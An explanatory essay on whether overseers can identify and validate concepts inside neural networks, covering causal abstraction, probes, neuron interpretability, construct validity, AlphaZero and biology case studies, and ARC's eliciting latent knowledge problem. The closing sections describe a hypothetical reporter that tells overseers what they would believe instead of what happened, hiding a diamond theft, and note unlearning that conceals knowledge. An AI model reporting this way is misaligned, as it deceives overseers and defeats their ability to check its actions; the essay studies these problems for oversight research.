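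Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. One of their tasks is to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The answer is "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one inner variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm passed the test perfectly on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

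The theorem applies to any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. It assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that every layer keeps all the information about the input. It also assumes that every layer has, for each possible output, a pattern of activity that would produce it, and that the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps. Under these assumptions, a perfect map exists. It can compute the algorithm's variables from the input information the layer still holds, and after a transfer it can set the activity to whatever makes the later layers give the required answer. In effect, the map runs the algorithm and uses the network for storage and output. This is close to Newman's objection to structural realism, because enough activations can fit any structure if there is no limit on which relations count.

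Probes have the same weakness. Suppose a network only copies two binary inputs. A linear probe for "exclusive or" can be right on at most three of the four input combinations. A probe with a hidden layer can be right on all four, but only because the probe computes "exclusive or" itself. Researchers debated for years how powerful a probe should be but, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled the question.

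### Limiting the map

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, a linear map matched the algorithm poorly at the start of training and better as the network learned the task, as it should if the map was reflecting what the network computed. The researchers lean towards this interpretation but say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes did better than the network itself, so it may have been doing part of the computation.

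Requiring a linear map can be too strict as well. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work in which GPT-2's features for the days of the week formed a circle, so no single direction shows which day it is. An overseer who looks only for single directions would miss such a variable, but allowing every map would lead them to find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues advise choosing which maps to allow case by case, depending on whether there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

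Overseers can also test the map on new kinds of input. The flexible map failed on sentences with names that weren't in its training data, although it had worked on new sentences with familiar names. An overseer may therefore give weight to a match if the map is simple, works on unfamiliar inputs and fails on a random network, but a match found with an unrestricted map is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

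### Varying the data

Overseers can also collect data that rule out the alternatives. Suppose a direction in a network's activations follows the load in ordinary operation. It might stand for the load or for the average gauge reading, since the two usually move together. If a technician jams the needles at low and then adds a heavy load, the load is high while the average reading stays low. A network that receives only the gauge readings can't follow the load in this test, but one that also has a camera might.

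Joshi and colleagues describe an automated version of this approach, the sparse shift autoencoder. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, though not their order or scale. It needs no concept labels, but whoever collects the pairs has to provide that variety.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) derives a guarantee for models that generate images from text: a learner can recover every concept individually if each concept depends on only a few others and some technical conditions hold. The paper treats a high-level concept such as a bicycle as the result of its parts, so an image counts as a bicycle only if the wheels, frame and handlebars fit together. This explains why the parts depend on one another without a separate link between every pair. Sparsity here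 means that concepts have few connections, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) only limits how many features are active at once. The guarantee also assumes that the simplest model that explains the data is the true one, and an overseer who relies on the guarantee has to defend that assumption for the system at hand.

### Back to single neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs because single neurons seemed unreadable. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and the leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative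 side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which used an older model and weaker tools, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

On this account, many neurons that seem to mix concepts first detected one concept and then came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one function. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

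The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), has more specific measurements from a related model. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised "expert" layers at each step, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also say that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

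Comparing against random text can miss that a description is too broad. If a neuron responds to passages about the Titanic but not to passages about other ships, the description "ships" would still separate the Titanic passages from random text. An accuracy of 95% is also too low for finding rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge mislabels 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, a passage that the judge labels active has only about a 2% chance of activating the neuron.

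*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. So even if overseers can interpret each neuron, they have far more neurons to interpret in a large model.

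*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from an Anthropic fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated kinds of input, those about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and those about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John, and an overseer who used the neuron to detect religious text would also flag password cracking. When neurons were judged by what they add to the output, they contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

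These readings also depend on the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a linear map for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Researchers compute it by averaging the effects of small changes over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some positions distorts the average, and they offer a corrected version. Better instruments may change what some neurons seem to contribute.

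Neurons have a clear advantage over SAE features because they are the network's own parts and don't depend on how a second network happened to train. But overseers who agree on the parts can still disagree about what they compute together. In the "exclusive or" experiment, for example, all 45,543 readings assigned logical steps to single neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. If a system stores the load in the same way, an overseer would have to read a combination of neurons and again justify choosing that combination.

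### Judging a reading by its use

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps people predict or control a system. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by success on practical tasks, chosen so that progress on them would also be progress towards a larger goal. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to break networks down completely into understandable parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers can learn less from reading the text.

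By this standard, single neurons do fairly well. In Part 2 of Shone and Dunlap's study, they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over outside the test. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. If a detector has caught misbehaviour in tests, an overseer may expect it to work on similar cases, but can't predict where it will stop working without knowing what it responds to.

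In one case in Shone and Dunlap's study, the practical test measured the wrong thing. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and check the result by asking the model questions about it. The models in the study did worse on these questions, as intended. But when the researchers looked at the neurons, they found that most of the methods tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

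## Can overseers check an AI system's invented concept against the world?

An overseer who has settled on one interpretation of a variable inside a network, though others may fit, still doesn't know whether the variable tracks anything outside the network. No sensor shows the true value for comparison. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and anxiety.

### Testing a variable by its predictions

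*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes how to test a measure of an unobserved attribute, or "construct", when there is no accepted right answer to compare it with. In the paper's example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety also has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition.

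The two explanations predict different results on other measures. In the example, the scores also correlate 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of how tense the student is, 0.55 with how badly the student's thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They barely correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A construct's nomological network, in Cronbach and Meehl's term, is the system of laws that connects it to observations and to other constructs. At least some of these laws must involve observables.

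The same evidence can set limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% (0.40 squared) of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% reflects it. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with success at a task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit is 36% (0.60 squared).

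In the machine with four gauges, an internal variable that represents the load should rise when a technician adds crates, predict wear on the bearings, and stay the same when someone repaints the machine. If one of these predictions fails, the fault could be in the overseer's interpretation of the variable, the overseer's theory of loads, or the measurement of wear. If all the predictions succeed, the overseer has good reason to adopt the interpretation but hasn't proved it.

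People can eventually come to trust a new measure over the judgements that first supported it. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt. They later trusted thermometers over their own skin, because different observers got the same reading and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature. An AI system's variable could likewise be better than human judgement, so people disagreeing with it doesn't show that it is wrong.

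The method requires people to agree on the network of laws. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggression and the first that it doesn't. When an AI system invents a concept, people may have no network to start from. Psychologists often neglect the method even for their own concepts. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

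### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to test invented concepts because the result of a game doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

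They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the network's activations, and that AlphaZero sometimes prefers one line of play to another because the concept is more present in it. For each position, they compared the activations along the chosen line, z⁺, with those along worse lines that AlphaZero had considered, z⁻. They then looked for the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

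v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

When AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced.

Fewer than 2 in 100 of the directions the researchers found passed both of their tests for useful concepts. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it and checked whether the student then chose the teacher's moves in new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

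Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player improved by one puzzle. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first round and 24 of 52 in the last.

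In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king's defences, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop to its natural square at once. That player found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying and in two of four afterwards. A player didn't learn another concept, which involved valuing space over winning back a pawn, and found the right move in one of its puzzles before studying but missed it in another afterwards.

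The players might have improved partly because they learned to expect surprising answers, or because the later puzzles were easier. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would help separate these explanations. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison for the student network, which learned more from positions that exemplified a concept than from random positions.

This study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the scores show that people can learn to use the concepts but not that the concepts are sound. People can test whether they are sound separately, by playing out the positions. The players also learned from examples, without a definition, so an overseer may be able to learn a concept that nobody can yet put into words.

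### Gaps in a protein database

Biologists can check some of a network's features against existing records. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, used sparse autoencoders to extract features from ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino-acid sequences of proteins. They compared the features with labels in Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed protein database. In each layer, up to 2,548 features matched a known biological concept, such as a binding site, but at most 46 neurons did. In a network with shuffled weights, no features matched these concepts, though hundreds matched individual types of amino acid.

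Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One feature was active at a particular amino acid in a pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou found a Nudix pattern listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. They found a missing label for a type of protein-cutting enzyme in the same way. A third feature suggested where certain molecules bind to proteins with no labelled binding sites, but these suggestions still need testing.

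InterPro supports the network's answer, but less strongly than a laboratory experiment would. It identifies patterns largely from protein sequences, the same kind of data that ESM-2 learned from, so both could make the same mistake. New concepts are the hardest to check this way because no database has an entry for them. In every layer, Swiss-Prot's concepts matched fewer than 20% of the features.

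For the others, Simon and Zou had a language model write descriptions and use them to predict how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. But a description can sound right and still be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature described as a pattern at one end of a protein, although it was also active at the other end. The paper therefore turns each description into a prediction that can be tested and proved wrong.

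Even features that match known biology can fail a stricter test. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, and matched 52.4% of its 82,525 features to entries in biological databases. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), Kendiukhov switched off features in Geneformer and a similar model, then compared the effects with experiments that suppressed individual genes in real cells. The direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. Kendiukhov concludes that the models had learned which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

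### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The company Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) reports a test on new patients. It examines Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, trained on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire found nine sparse-autoencoder features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most.

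They then tested fragment length without the network. They used data from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, to choose 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates and fit a simple statistical model. With so many candidates and so few people, some measurements would separate patients from healthy people by chance, so the important test was on 25 people from a different study.

In that test, the model would give a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person 78% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 56% to 95%, from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. Models based on the chemical marks or on the types of cell the DNA came from scored 55% and 54%, but their intervals overlap with the first model's. A model combining all three kinds of measurement scored 84%. It scored only 51% on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it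 doesn't simply detect any brain disease. This result is useful in the same way as the near-zero correlations in Cronbach and Meehl's example.

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might predict the diagnosis because of how the data were collected rather than because of the disease. A larger study could help settle this, because laboratories can measure fragment length directly. The network pointed to a variable that people already knew how to measure but hadn't linked to Alzheimer's.

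### New words for machine concepts

Some useful internal variables will not match any quantity that people can already name. *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to discuss them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* by adding a new word to a small language model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, on 2,100 examples of answers with a particular quality, such as being one sentence long.

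When the researchers then used the word in a request, it closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the examples, on average across seven qualities. The model could also describe what the word meant, although it had never seen a description. To check these descriptions, the researchers put them into the request in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. But for a word that made the model overuse "like", the description closed only 32% of the gap, while the word closed all of it.

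When prompted for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack", which makes no sense to people as a synonym. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of another model's answers from 37 sentences to 4.

In these experiments, the researchers chose the concepts and already knew what most of them meant. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work, says it isn't yet known when models can describe what they have learned. The test checks only whether a description affects a model in the same way as the word does, so a word could pass even if, like "Vulcan", it referred to nothing.

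In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether models use distinctions that no human concept captures. They point out that an idealised, infinite set of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no description. This doesn't show that any trained model uses such a property. A real computer also has finitely many states, so someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, though the list might be far too long to read.

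Pierucci and colleagues also separate finding an internal variable from interpreting it, a distinction that is more useful to an overseer. Researchers can locate a variable, change it and measure the effects without knowing what it means. For example, they could not name two of the double pendulum's four variables, but they could check that the four together predicted the video. Similarly, if a medical model uses an unnamed variable to predict which patients will get worse, doctors can check the predictions against what later happens to those patients.

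### The diamond in the vault

An overseer can't use this kind of test if the outcome is hidden. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

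Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or make the camera keep showing the diamond after it is gone. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the network presumably had to represent the tampering somehow. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report such facts.

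The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the network, the "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the variables in the network's world model that correspond to the diamond's location and answers from them. This requires the same kind of correspondence as solving the pointers problem. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

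| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can provide reliable answers only for cases like the first two rows, where both reporters answer correctly, so more training on such cases can't separate the two reporters. Mistakes in people's answers favor the human simulator. If 1% of 10,000 training answers are wrong because the video misled people, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers to those 100 questions are marked wrong.

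This problem arises even when the concepts are clear. Christiano and colleagues consider only plain questions that the system understands and knows the answers to. They leave out borderline cases, such as whether a diamond is still the same one after someone takes it apart and rebuilds it.

### Proposed remedies and counterexamples

ARC treats its research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any possible case where the method would produce a dishonest reporter. A counterexample therefore shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

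One proposal for getting better answers is to have a trusted person tamper with the camera and record what really happened. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software. This person exploits one of them, but an observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives wrong answers, but one that simulates a more careful observer, who checks all 100, does as well as the direct translator. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

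AI assistants could teach people the missing physics. But ordinary training might find useful patterns with far fewer resources than any process that also helps people understand them, and ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the system without it. Another proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would most improve its predictions. But the best model might have no variable for diamonds, so people couldn't use it to answer the question.

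Other proposals keep the same training answers but penalise some feature of the human simulator.

| What training penalises | Why this should favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs only a dictionary between two models, while the simulator needs a whole model of human thinking | If the network's world model is large enough, the dictionary is more complex than the model of human thinking |
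| Computing time | It can look up what the network has already worked out | Working out what people would believe may be easy in the training cases |
| Using late steps of the network's calculation | It can answer before the network has worked out the final video | The network may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
| Working with many different networks | Its dictionary fits only one network | The simulator can add a check that makes it give nonsense answers with any other network |
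| Inconsistent answers across cases | True answers to related questions fit together | A dishonest reporter can also work out answers that look consistent |

For the third row, Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is not yet settled. A reporter that stops at the first settled answer would report that the diamond is safe.

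They found the penalty on computing time more promising than the earlier proposals because, with suitable training cases, simulating people might take too much computing time. Penalising inconsistency could help, since a dishonest reporter might then have to consider many other cases before each answer. In 2021 they expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or in understanding why the problem is hard.

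### Where the problem stands in 2026

The problem remains open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) restates it with an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The developers measure rainfall and temperature but not sunshine, so sunshine can affect their feedback only through those measurements. If they reward the system for agreeing with them, it does at least as well by reporting what they would infer about sunshine as by reporting its own best guess.

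In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a system learns during training to adjust its answers to evaluators of varying quality. After training, users ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The hope that this will work rests partly on earlier evidence that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be right, and that their activations contain information related to truth even without training on labelled examples.

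This could work if the system learns that a better evaluator is closer to the truth. But it might instead learn that a better evaluator notices more clues in the video, and then extrapolate to one who notices all of them. Both patterns fit the training data, but they give different answers when the clues are missing. ARC's example of the observer who checks all 100 weaknesses is similar.

### Outcomes that people can't see

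In the chess, biology and medical cases, the evidence came from something the network didn't control, such as a diagnosis or an experiment on real cells. In the vault, however, the system chooses the actions that determine what people see. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem, in which a test is a poor measure of ability if coaching raises pupils' scores but not their performance at school. A system that selects plans by how they look on camera can likewise improve what the camera shows without improving what actually happens. A reading that was accurate while nobody was tampering may therefore become inaccurate.

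Some hidden outcomes become visible later. For example, if a thief covers the pedestal with a painted screen, the screen may eventually tear, revealing the theft. Overseers can record the reporter's answers and compare them with what they later discover, but this only tests its answers about thefts that leave traces.

Overseers can also inspect the vault at random. If the reporter is wrong in 1% of cases, 300 inspections have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, assuming each inspection reveals the truth. If the reporter is wrong only when the fake diamond would also fool the inspector, inspections will not catch the errors.

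People accept some measurements that they can't check directly. Physicists can't put a thermometer in the Sun, but they are confident about its temperature because well-tested laws connect it to things they can measure. Overseers could similarly trust a reporter's answer about a hidden theft if they understood how the reporter produces its answers.

Overseers could investigate this by changing the part of the network that represents the diamond's location while keeping the predicted video the same. This should change a direct translator's answer but not a human simulator's. Overseers would first have to find that part of the network using cases where they know the diamond's location, and then show that the network uses the same part to represent the location in thefts that nobody can detect.
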